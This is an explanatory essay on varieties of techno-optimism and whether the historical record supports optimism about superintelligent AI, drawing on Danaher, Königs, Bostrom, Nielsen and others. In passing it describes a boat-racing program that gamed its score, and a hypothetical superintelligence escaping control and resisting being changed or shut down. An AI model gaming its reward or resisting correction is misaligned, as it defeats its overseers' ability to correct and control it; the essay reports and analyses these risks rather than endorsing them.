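# Techno-optimism and the risk from AI: unconditional, conditional and selective versions

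## What is techno-optimism, and what makes it conditional?

Techno-optimism is the view that technology plays a key part in making the world good, or at least better. It is common in industry and government but less common in universities, where many scholars regard it as a kind of faith. Techno-optimists usually begin by pointing to the past two or three centuries, in which people came to live longer and far fewer of their children died. They disagree about whether that pattern will last, what it depends on and whether it covers every technology. They disagree most sharply about advanced artificial intelligence, which may bring larger benefits than any earlier invention. Some of the people who expect those benefits also fear that it could end human life or human control over the future.

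### Forecasts, stances and the danger from AI

People use the word "optimist" for someone who makes a confident forecast and for someone who takes a stance. A forecast about technology is a belief about what engineers will manage to build, and when. In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher describes a stance as a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person holds to over time, rather like a policy. He takes this notion from Paul Prescott's work on pessimism.

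In his talk *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls himself both "a true technology optimist" and "deeply afraid". These are compatible because his optimism is mostly a forecast. To Clark, a pessimist thinks that human-level AI is impossible, while an optimist expects that people can build it, perhaps soon, and that it will be powerful and confusing. By that definition, someone who felt sure that AI would destroy humanity next year would be an extreme optimist. Clark also hopes that people will manage to make AI work "with us and for us", but he says that success is not certain.

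The economics writer Noah Smith makes the same distinction in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, published on Noahpinion in October 2023. He calls the belief that plenty of useful technology remains to be discovered "positive" techno-optimism, and the belief that new technology will make the world better "normative" techno-optimism. Smith expects huge advances in autonomous drones over the coming decade, but he also expects armies to be their main users, so he is a positive techno-optimist about drones but not a normative one.

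People disagree about how much of the dispute over AI is about forecasts. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, that techno-utopians and techno-pessimists differ more in disposition and mood than on technical questions. Hinton attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed". If he is right, better technical evidence will persuade people less than one might hope. But mood cannot fully explain the disagreement, because people with the same temperament can still assign different odds to a disaster, and those odds matter a great deal when the disaster is large enough.

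The disaster in question is an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, in *Existential Risks*, for a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically" curtail its prospects. He excludes catastrophes from which humanity could recover, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, however horrible they would be. The definition does include outcomes in which people survive but lose for good their power to decide their own future, which writers on AI often call permanent disempowerment.

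Concern about AI centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) defines a superintelligent system as one that could rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent person at nearly all such tasks. He excludes games like noughts and crosses, which people already play about as well as possible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, requiring only that a system learn to match people or do somewhat better. A superintelligence might escape human direction. In its summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes this "loss of control" as a hypothesised risk in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control.

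Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. Clark illustrates the difficulty with a boat-racing game. In 2016, at the AI company OpenAI, he and Dario Amodei published a recording of a program that had learned to steer the boat by trial and error, with the game's score as its reward. The trainers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the program maximised its score by endlessly circling back to drive through the same high-scoring barrel, bouncing off walls and catching fire along the way. Clark thinks the same problem arises when developers train a language model on a measure that only roughly tracks helpfulness.

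The two halves of the definition of alignment can conflict. Nielsen points out that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still do enormous damage if its user were a doomsday cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which tried in the 1980s and 1990s to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone. He thinks the basic problem is how much power such a system confers, whoever holds it. Someone can therefore be quite hopeful about alignment in the narrow sense of obedience and still think the existential risk from AI is considerable.

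### Danaher's definition: the good prevails over the bad

Danaher's paper opens with a 2019 exchange in which a journalist asked Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, what people could do about climate change. Bezos answered that with enough ingenuity and determination "you can invent your way out of any box". The remark is plainly optimistic, but it doesn't specify how good things will get or how much technology will contribute. Danaher wants to give the loose term "techno-optimism" more structure. He proposes how people should use it if they want to argue about it properly, rather than recording how they ordinarily use it.

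Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that the good prevails over the bad, or will come to do so, and that technology plays a key role in bringing this about. The good prevails if there is more good than bad on balance, now or in the future, usually for humanity as a whole. Someone who thinks that life is already good on balance, and that the task is to keep it so against serious threats, can therefore be an optimist without expecting any improvement. So can a fatalist who believes that technology will save people whatever they do. "Technology" here means everything a society's inventors and producers create. Danaher accepts that a person can be optimistic about a particular technology, such as the mobile phone or the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but he thinks the stance is most interesting when it concerns technology in general.

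Optimists can differ over how far the good prevails, how certain that is and how much technology contributes to it. Danaher sets out three sample positions.

| Form | How far the good prevails | How certain this is | What technology contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain, or necessary | It is both necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | It is important |
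| Weak | By a marginal distance | Possible | It is important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

The rows are illustrations, and Danaher allows people to mix entries from different rows. Such mixing is natural with AI, where someone may believe that superintelligence would make life enormously better but that this outcome is merely possible. That puts them in the top row for degree and the bottom row for certainty. Calling them simply "strong" or "weak" would hide the part of their view that bears on the risk.

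Danaher's definition of techno-optimism requires the good to outweigh the bad, whereas most people would say that a techno-optimist is someone who thinks technology makes things better. He argues that improvement alone is not enough by imagining a future just like the present, in which life is bad on balance, except that everyone gets an extra ice cream each week. That future is better than the present, but it gives nobody a reason for optimism. One could require a substantial improvement instead, but would then have to decide whether that means ten times better or a hundred. Danaher thinks the least arbitrary threshold is an improvement large enough to put the good ahead of the bad, as his definition requires.

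A year later, Danaher (2023) returned to the point in *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, which discusses the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner. Sorgner calls himself a "positive pessimist" because he thinks life is mostly suffering but technology relieves some of it. Danaher asks, "Better relative to what?" He sees no sense in calling the outlook optimistic if technology only adds a few pleasant moments to a life of pain.

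### Königs's reply: what matters is the spread of outcomes

In *What is Techno-Optimism?*, a short response to Danaher's paper, Peter Königs (2022) finds the threshold implausible. He argues that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world a much better place is a techno-optimist, even if she has never considered whether good outweighs evil in the universe. The threshold is even less plausible for single technologies. An optimist about CRISPR has to expect it to do more good than harm, but hardly has to expect it to make good outweigh bad in the world as a whole. Danaher could keep the threshold for technology as a whole and drop it for single technologies, but Königs considers this ad hoc.

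Königs also objects that Danaher's concept doesn't suit the purpose of the inquiry. He accepts that Danaher may depart from ordinary usage if the new concept serves the inquiry better. But people want to know whether to be optimistic about technology, he says, mainly because they must decide whether to leave it alone, regulate it or stop it. For that decision, they need to know whether technology will make things better or worse. Whether the world ends up good overall is a separate question that matters less in practice.

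Königs defines a techno-optimist as someone who believes that technology has a favourable "impact/probability distribution", his term for a list of possible outcomes with a rough probability and a rough value for each. The distribution is favourable if people should prefer the arrival of the technology to the status quo. He uses this definition because the formula "technology makes things better" ignores uncertainty. Nobody knows what a new technology will do, and such a list is the best people can have. The definition also works for one technology at a time.

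Three cases show how the definition works. In the first, a person is certain that a technology will do more good than harm. In the second, she thinks it will very probably do a great deal of good, with a small chance of a negligible net harm. She is an optimist about the technology in both cases. In the third, the one that matters for AI, she thinks a technology has about an 80% chance of a positive overall effect and about a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Königs considers her a pessimist, even though she thinks a good result is four times as likely as a bad one. He adds that if somebody said we could be optimistic about AI because it had only a 20% chance of destroying civilisation, we would take it for a cynical joke.

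A little arithmetic brings out what this verdict assumes. Write *B* for the value of the benefit and *L* for the value that extinction would destroy, both measured from the status quo. If one simply averages over the outcomes, the expected gain is

0.8 × *B* − 0.2 × *L*,

which is positive only if *B* is more than a quarter of *L*. Königs does not commit himself to averaging, and his example puts no size on the benefit. To call the distribution unfavourable one must believe either that the benefit is worth less than a quarter of everything that extinction would take away, or that people should not gamble with extinction even at good average odds. Both beliefs are reasonable, and most people probably hold at least one of them. But someone who expected an almost unimaginably good future from AI could accept the same 80 and 20, reject both beliefs and come out an optimist. Königs concedes that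 many distributions are harder to judge than his three. He asks how small the risk of extinction would have to be before people should welcome superintelligent AI, and he gives no figure.

Danaher's definition classifies the same person differently. In the moderate row of his table, the good need only be more likely than not to prevail, and 80% is well above that threshold. The benefit she expects must also leave the good ahead of the bad, and because Danaher is concerned with technology as a whole, she must think AI important enough to determine how technology as a whole turns out. Many people who worry about superintelligence would accept both conditions. With the same beliefs, she is then a moderate techno-optimist for Danaher and a pessimist about AI for Königs. She would remain a moderate techno-optimist if her estimate of the extinction risk rose from 20% to 40%. But if she shared Sorgner's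 view of life and expected AI only to reduce the suffering, she would not meet Danaher's definition even with no risk of extinction.

Danaher could answer that a person may expect the good to win and still refuse to stake humanity on it. That is fair as a description of outlooks, but it means that knowing someone is an optimist in Danaher's sense tells us very little about whether they want AI built. Königs's definition is more useful for the decision about AI because it includes the size of the possible loss as well as the likelihood. However, Königs compares the arrival of a technology only with the status quo, and so leaves out the possibility that it arrives later with better odds. The person with the 80/20 odds might welcome the same technology in fifteen years if researchers had by then cut the 20 to something tiny. Many people who call their optimism conditional want something like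 this.

### Three senses of "conditional"

A conditional techno-optimist believes that technology will do great good if some condition holds. Writers who use the word "conditional", or a similar one, have at least three different conditions in mind: good institutions, human effort, and the right choice of technology.

Danaher makes techno-optimism conditional on institutions. Machines do not appear by themselves, and many serve bad ends as readily as good ones. He notes that hardly anyone saw the nuclear bomb as the start of an era of hope. A society that wants a good future therefore needs ways to generate ideas, select among them and turn the chosen ones into working things. He worries most about the selection. Markets select ideas that make a profit, democracies those that a majority likes, scientific institutions those that are replicated and win the approval of peers, and legal systems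 those that conform to the rules. None of them selects ideas because they help the good to prevail, although profit and popularity correlate with it to some extent. An AI system could be profitable, popular, scientifically impressive and legal, and still be dangerous. Danaher concludes that any plausible techno-optimism depends on the right mix of material technology and social institutions, and he defends a modest version that rests on people's collective power to build both.

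The economist Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize for his work on how innovation drives growth, emphasizes effort. His *Conditional Optimism* distinguishes two kinds of optimism. A complacent optimist resembles a child who expects presents and only has to wait for them. A conditional optimist resembles a child who wants a treehouse and believes that they can build a very good one if they find the materials and talk their friends into helping. Steven Pinker (2018) adopted the distinction in *Enlightenment Now*.

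Romer's argument for conditional optimism starts from two centuries of natural resource prices, charted by Martin Stuermer and Gregor Schwerhoff. Over that time, annual extraction grew by a factor of between a hundred and a thousand, yet prices showed no long-run tendency to rise. Romer says this is because people kept inventing better ways to extract resources, and the cost of inventing them was so small compared with the benefit that it was easy to overlook. Progress happens because of things that people do, so the right response to a good record is to do more of them.

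Romer also concludes from the same chart that small incentives are enough to produce a lot of innovation, and that bad incentives produce harmful innovation just as easily. In an interview with Marketplace (2018), he gave the example of fracking, which he called an amazing feat of discovery that made oil and gas much cheaper to extract when the air already had too much carbon in it. The same effort would have done more good in solar power. He proposes a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low and rises on a schedule everyone can see, so that inventors start looking for ways to avoid it at once. His full condition is therefore more demanding than the treehouse suggests, because policy also has to guide people's effort toward beneficial discoveries and away from harmful ones.

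Smith makes a similar distinction between passive, or "unconditional", optimists and active, or "conditional", ones. Passive optimists think that technology will keep advancing, or keep improving life, no matter what anyone does. Active optimists think that it will do so only if people take the right steps. Smith places himself mostly among the active optimists.

Conditional optimism can be sincere and still come with a gloomy forecast, because believing that all will be well if we do the right things leaves open how likely we are to do them. Suppose someone puts the chance of a good outcome at 95% if governments and companies act sensibly and at 30% if they do not, and thinks there is a 50% chance that they will. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 62.5%. Conditional optimists like to talk about the 95%, but Königs would need the 62.5%. Romer seems aware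 of the difference. He is confident about what a carbon tax would achieve but much less confident that the United States will adopt one soon. He compares the country to the richest child in the neighbourhood, who wants a treehouse and complains that there is no point in trying.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and media, replied to Smith that a view with so many conditions needs another name. Karpf sees techno-optimism as a political project to shield investors and founders from democratic accountability. He argues that anyone who thinks technology improves the world only under the right policies should oppose that project, and he suggests the term "tech-pragmatism" for their view. He has a point about who else uses the word "techno-optimism". Still, Danaher's weak and moderate forms and Königs's definition all allow a techno-optimist to want strict regulation, and Romer's economics predates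 the current dispute. If only the most uncompromising techno-optimists kept the word, it would be harder to see what they share with the others.

In the last sense, optimism depends on which technology is meant. A person can think the general record of technology excellent and still believe that a particular technology, or the order in which several arrive, calls for different treatment. In *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, a reply to the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus distinguishes people who declare a good future inevitable from people who recognise the risks and work to deal with them. Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, counts himself among the latter. His distinction is about effort, but his evidence is about particular technologies. He complains that the manifesto omits thalidomide, Chernobyl, global warming and the threat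 of nuclear war, as well as the airworthiness rules that have made flying so safe. On this view, technologies fail in different ways, and "technology" in general is too broad a category to be for or against.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, holds that techno-optimism was right for nearly all of human history and that its critics still underrate what technology and free markets have done for health and wealth. His reservations come from the growing scale of war, of exploitation and of the harm that a few reckless or malicious people could do, and above all from the prospect of AI systems that are more intelligent than people and have values of their own. As an alternative, which he calls techno-humanism, he calls for progress in understanding human values, institutions and artificial minds, so that people can direct more powerful technologies when they arrive. Ngo thinks that the most likely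 outcome with AI is a good one, and he says he shares the techno-optimists' goal but disagrees with them about the order of the steps toward it.

Nielsen's version starts from the possibility of "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary means could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects scientists to discover some eventually if research continues under present institutions, and superintelligence would make this happen sooner. Some recipes might have no workable defence except suppressing the branches of science that lead to them. Nielsen still wants to be an optimist. He distinguishes a foolish optimist, who denies the risk like a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and ignores the disease, from a wise one, who fully faces the risk and then works to overcome it. He calls his programme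 "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with AI's capabilities, including the kinds of safety that markets will not supply.

Smith shows how someone can be conditional in one of these senses and not in another. He believes that good results depend on policy, and he lists institutions that produced them in the past, from labour regulation that made factory work tolerable to consumer protection that made meat and air travel safe. His optimism is therefore thoroughly conditional on effort and institutions, but much less so on the choice of technology. He argues that an inventor gives society new options, and society decides what to do with them. He treats the classic arguments for refusing to build certain technologies, including nuclear weapons and AI, as signs that the person who refuses has lost faith in society's ability to choose. He could therefore endorse Andreessen's manifesto,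 with some reservations, in the same month that Marcus attacked it. Nielsen worries as much as Smith about institutions, but thinks there may be discoveries that no society could handle.

"Unconditional" is ambiguous in the same way. Smith's unconditional optimist expects progress, or its benefits, to arrive whatever people do. In the debate over AI, the more important kind of unconditional techno-optimist demands that technology as a whole, including AI, advance as fast as possible. They may well think that progress takes great effort and that regulators could easily stop it.

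The table sorts the camps by what they think people should do about the speed and direction of technology. The camps partly overlap, and Nielsen's coceleration combines elements of the conditional and selective views. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is a leading advocate of selective acceleration, and Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that neither "stop" nor "go faster" fully describes his position.

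| Camp | Position |
|---|---|
| Unconditional techno-optimism | Technological progress as a whole should go as fast as possible, with no exception for AI. |
| Conditional techno-optimism | Technology will bring great good if certain conditions hold, such as sound institutions, deliberate effort or proven safety. |
| Selective acceleration | People should speed up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. |
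| Precautionary view | People should hold back a technology that may do grave or irreversible harm until its developers show that it is safe enough. |

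## Does the record of past technology support optimism about AI?

The best-known optimists of recent years argue from history. Steven Pinker in *Enlightenment Now*, Matt Ridley in *The Rational Optimist* (2010) and Hans Rosling in *Factfulness* (2018) cite long-run statistics about human life, most of which show improvement. Critics dispute some of the charts, but few deny the main trends. It is much less clear whether anyone can infer from those trends how superintelligence will turn out.

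### A long improvement and a recent stall

According to Our World in Data, about half of all children in pre-modern societies died before the end of puberty. Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, use a narrower measure, death before the age of five. More than two in five newborns died that young in 1800, nearly one in four in 1950, one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024. The official United Nations estimate, published in UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), is that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024. At the 1990 rate, the same number of births would have led to about 12 million deaths.

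Average life expectancy across the world rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*. It more than doubled in every region, and people gained years at all ages, so lower infant mortality explains only part of the increase. The number of people in extreme poverty, now defined as living on less than $3 a day, fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates that the share of the world's people in extreme poverty fell from around 60% in 1950 to around 10% today. He warns that the early figures are uncertain, because few countries ran surveys then and he had to extrapolate from economic growth.

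Most of these improvements have slowed in the past decade. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) reports that the decline in child mortality has slowed by more than 60% since 2015. The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected that child deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time in a generation, to 4.8 million. The foundation uses a different data series from the UN's, so the two totals are not comparable. Mahler calculates that if countries stay on their present paths, extreme poverty will rise to about 15% of the world's population by 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people. This slowdown does not cancel two centuries of gains, but a forecast that extended the 1990 to 2015 trend would have been too hopeful about the following decade.

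### Danaher's template and its critics

An argument for optimism needs more than good statistics. Danaher builds a template for one from a 1966 paper by the philosopher Margaret Boden. The template has a facts premise about how things are or will be, a values premise that gives the criteria for judging them, and an evaluation premise that, by those criteria, the good probably prevails over the bad. For techno-optimism, Danaher adds a technology premise that technology probably plays a key role in making the evaluation true.

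Pinker's book fits the template well. His values include long life, health, wealth, equal rights, democracy and a clean environment. His facts are the trends of the past 250 to 300 years, and he credits much of the improvement to innovations in farming and medicine. At most, this shows that life is good now and that technology helped make it so. Optimism about AI concerns the future, and Danaher notes that the present might be wonderful just before things get much worse. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, use predictions for the facts premise instead. Some of them are gloomy about the present because people still age and die.

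Danaher considers five critiques of arguments of this kind. One is that the optimist has chosen the wrong values. Someone who prefers a simple life, for example, gains nothing from more income and a wider choice of goods. Optimists usually respond by picking a large set of values and arguing that life is improving on all of them, so that critics must either concede or deny that anything has value. Danaher calls this "pluralistic overwhelm". It works less well for values that the optimists leave out. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), calls the effect of progress on people overwhelmingly positive so far but finds its effect on animals harder to judge, given factory farming. Disputes about values matter less for extinction by AI, which would be a disaster under almost any set of values.

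According to the treadmill critique, which Danaher takes from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, people get used to each improvement and then feel no better off than before. This may be true of how satisfied people feel, but a child's survival remains a benefit even after the parents get used to it.

Critics also argue that progress uses up finite resources. Optimists point out that industry now needs less material for the same product. For example, an aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. The critics answer that total use often rises even when each product needs less, and that carbon emissions in particular have continued to grow. Danaher thinks the optimist can still reply that growth ultimately depends on ideas, which do not run out, or that technology could support an economy that doesn't grow. In a cosmic version of the critique, the universe eventually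 runs down and every achievement is lost. Danaher replies that physics is incomplete and might leave some way out, though he admits this is very speculative.

### Did technology do it, and can anyone know that it will again?

The insufficiency critique is that machines alone did not produce the good record. Danaher accepts this, so he makes techno-optimism conditional on institutions, and he finds that most of the optimists accept it too. Ridley and the economist Andrew McAfee give much of the credit to markets, the writer Ramez Naam adds modern science, and Pinker adds liberal democracy and Enlightenment reason. But ideas and institutions are not sufficient without the technology itself. Leonardo, for example, sketched a helicopter but had no working machine.

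The recent stall is strong evidence that inventions are not enough without good institutions. Pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria remain leading killers of children after the first month of life, and UN IGME holds that the tools to end preventable child deaths already exist but need much wider use. Mahler finds conflict, poor economic management or high corruption in all but ten of 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10% by 2050. More invention would help these countries, but the lack of it is not their main problem. The historical record is therefore one of technology combined with fairly capable governments, health services and markets. Anyone who extends it to AI has to argue that institutions of similar quality will be ready for AI in time.

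Danaher considers the irrationality critique the most significant of the five. Optimism requires predictions about technologies that do not exist yet, and nobody can make such predictions reliably. He cites Michael Keary, who found that climate modellers often assume smooth technological improvement, although past innovation came in bursts and depended heavily on luck. The philosopher Alexander Wilson goes further and calls techno-optimism a superstition. He argues that without dependable probabilities, optimists must be relying on a hidden belief that the future will reach back and reward them for their confidence.

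Danaher grants that the critique is in a sense "unassailable", since predictions more than a few years ahead are dubious, but he thinks optimists have two responses. If life is good now, they can aim to keep it near its present state, which takes practical work but no faith in unknown inventions. They can also point out that pessimists are no better at predicting the future, so the same ignorance undermines both sides. Neither response gives much support to optimism about AI. Superintelligence would be a huge departure from the present, so the aim of preserving what we have is, if anything, a reason to be wary of it. And even if both sides are equally ignorant, the options still differ, because people who wait and turn out to have been too cautious can go ahead later, whereas extinction is final.

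### The urn of inventions

A good record can mislead, as Bostrom illustrates by comparing invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". He attributes this to luck rather than any special care or wisdom. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

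The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is much like the present one. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned acts, there is no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. "Devastation", which is a lower bar than existential risk, means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade.

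Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, names a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with present institutions. He implicitly believed this for most of his life, as many scientists and engineers do, and he suspects that it underlies much of the disagreement about AI.

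A black ball could do its damage in several ways. Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody could have known that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any disturbed or vengeful person could have destroyed a city. Other black balls would give powerful states a strong incentive to strike first, or give millions of ordinary people an incentive to cause small harms that add up to disaster. In a footnote, Bostrom extends the point about incentives to a race for superintelligence, in which the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

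A long safe record is good evidence that fatal inventions are not common, but weak evidence that there are none. Suppose that one ball in a thousand is black and that the draws are independent. The chance of drawing a thousand balls without a black one is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A civilisation could easily have this perfect record and still face a 63% chance of disaster over the next thousand draws. The record is stronger evidence against a more dangerous urn. If one ball in a hundred were black, the probability of a thousand safe draws would be only about 1 in 23,000. The calculation also assumes that every draw is equally risky, which favours the optimist because later inventions tend to be more powerful than earlier ones.

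Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further. If most of a thousand civilisations had each drawn a black ball from their own urn and been destroyed, historians in the rest would still report a spotless record, just as they would if no urn contained any black balls. Our safe past is therefore weak evidence that our world is safe rather than lucky. The record is also far worse for peoples harmed by other people's technology. Bostrom suggests that European ocean-going ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and that the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped to finish off the Neanderthals.

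Survivorship bias hides only the catastrophes that kill everyone, however. Survivors can still count the near misses, but they disagree about how close those came to disaster. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War. He also cites the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability of such a war was very low throughout.

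The fact that no catastrophe has happened by chance is little guide to what scientists, or an AI system that is better at science than they are, might find. An optimist might argue that if some simple process could destroy the world, nature or accident would surely have started it by now. Nielsen thinks this is reasonable up to a point, but he sees a serious flaw in it. Water molecules, for instance, can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements have occurred by chance in billions of years. A person who understands water could go straight to the dangerous ones, and new weapons usually come from this sort of directed search.

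A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objects that the urn metaphor makes disaster look inevitable for anyone who keeps drawing, although Bostrom does not claim this. The colour of a ball can also depend on the circumstances when people draw it. Nielsen points out that a pathogen may devastate one population but barely affect another that has immunity, and that long-range nuclear missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield exists before many countries deploy them. On this view, people can change the odds before they draw if they recognise the danger early enough.

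### Correction, and whether there will be a second try

Optimists can also point to the many technologies that did serious harm which people later repaired, often with better technology. Coal smoke contributed to the deaths of thousands of Londoners in December 1952, and Parliament responded with the Clean Air Act of 1956, after which households moved to cleaner fuels. Power companies fitted equipment that removed much of the sulphur behind acid rain. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers found substitutes. If this pattern is usual, the harms of a new technology are mostly temporary, and people who halt its development may be left with a crude and dirty early version.

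The mathematician John von Neumann took a cautious version of this view in his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which Nielsen quotes at length. Von Neumann thought the most hopeful answer was that humanity had faced similar tests before and had come through, "after varying amounts of trouble". But he also thought that people had absorbed the shocks of earlier technologies by spreading their activities over a larger area, which they could no longer do once technology's effects reached the whole Earth.

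The one-try objection builds on this difference. People can correct a failure only if they survive it and still have the power to act. Londoners could see and smell the smog, most of them lived through it, and a coal fire cannot stop its owner from putting it out. A superintelligence that had escaped human control might well resist attempts to change it or turn it off, and it would be better than people at planning. The first serious failure could then leave nobody able to build an improved version. Even with an ordinary technology, correction could become impossible if the harm came late enough. Bostrom imagines that the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which are also potent greenhouse gases, had been useful on a far larger scale and had affected the climate only after a long delay. Governments might then have acted too late.

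Optimists can reply that superintelligence will not be the first AI anyone builds. Developers are releasing a long sequence of weaker systems, whose failures do limited damage and give researchers something to study. This is a good reply, and it makes AI look less like a single gamble. But it succeeds only if the weak systems fail visibly and the lessons from them still hold for systems strong enough to stop people from correcting them.

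Two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons suggest how far people can rely on such lessons. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, realised that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that this would not happen, and the first nuclear test, Trinity, confirmed the result in 1945. People had foreseen a catastrophe that would have allowed no second try, and had correctly calculated beforehand that it would not occur. Yet in 1954, after nearly nine years of experience with nuclear explosions, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, and at most 8, because they assumed that only one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute. Both did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its fallout poisoned people on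 nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom remarks that we may have been lucky that the scientists got this calculation wrong and not the one about the atmosphere. They could correct the Castle Bravo mistake because its effects, though terrible, were limited.

### Is "technology" one category?

Some people who worry about AI object to arguing from the record of technology at all. They call it a "bucket error", which means treating several separate matters as one. The original example is a girl who bursts into tears when she hears that she has misspelled a word, because she has put "spells correctly" and "can be a writer" in the same bucket. The critics argue that people likewise put ploughs, glucose monitors, computer viruses and nerve gas into a bucket marked "technology" and then like or dislike them all together, though these things have little in common except that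 they extend what people can do. The critics add that enthusiasts tend to leave out weapons when they list technology's successes. Governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons for decades without holding back progress in general, so selective restraint is itself part of technology's good record.

AI's prospects look different depending on which category we put it in. As an industrial technology it is comparable to electricity, as a weapon to the atomic bomb, and as a new kind of mind that may surpass ours to *Homo sapiens* arriving among the Neanderthals. Expertise in the wrong category can make a person confidently mistaken. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, a senior American military officer in the Second World War, who said, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but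 his sound knowledge of ordinary explosives did not apply to nuclear fission.

Defenders of the record answer that a broad category is better than none, since there are no past superintelligences to study. A narrow category that seems to fit AI closely will contain few cases, and people can choose it to get the answer they already want. The broad category contains thousands of cases, most of them good, including many inventions that frightened people at the time. On this view, "new technology is usually good" is like the rule that lying is usually wrong. It has exceptions, but anyone who claims one should have strong evidence.

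This is a reasonable place to begin, and it puts the burden of argument on the pessimist. But it is a limited answer to the fear of AI, because the rule is about what usually happens and the fear is about something unusual. Königs's pessimist, who gives AI an 80% chance of a good result, can accept the rule without changing her mind. The historical record supports her 80% but gives little help in estimating the other 20%. That requires looking at how people train AI systems, what the systems can do, and who could stop them if something went wrong.

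### Optimism as an attitude

If the record cannot settle the odds, an optimist may decide to defend optimism as an attitude instead of a forecast. This is Danaher's final answer to the charge of irrationality. He gives up the strong forms of techno-optimism as indefensible and keeps a modest one, which consists of four claims:

1. It is rational to believe that technology can play a key role in making the good prevail, and perhaps that it probably will.
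2. Whether it does depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together, including the goals they choose and the institutions they build.
3. If people believe that they can succeed, they become more likely to act in ways that bring success about.
4. People should therefore cultivate this belief and act on it.

The claim that belief helps bring about success comes from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's work on optimism and agency. She draws on psychological studies in which people who believed they could influence events tended to do better. Sandra Murray and her colleagues found this among people who idealised their romantic partners, and Shelley Taylor and her colleagues found it among patients with HIV and breast cancer. The patients may have felt less stress, and they were more inclined to protect their health. Bortolotti argues that optimism helps when it leads people to make realistic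 plans and carry them out, not when they sit back in the belief that everything will be fine.

Danaher extends this from individuals to humanity as a whole, where the evidence is thinner. A patient who believes she can influence her illness is more likely to take her medicine, so her confidence tends to make her safer. With AI, confidence can also increase the risk. A company confident that it can control superintelligence may put more effort into safety, but it may also build superintelligence sooner. Belief in collective agency also does not favour any one policy. Someone convinced that humanity can choose its future might work on better alignment methods or on a treaty to halt development, and could cite all four claims in support of either.

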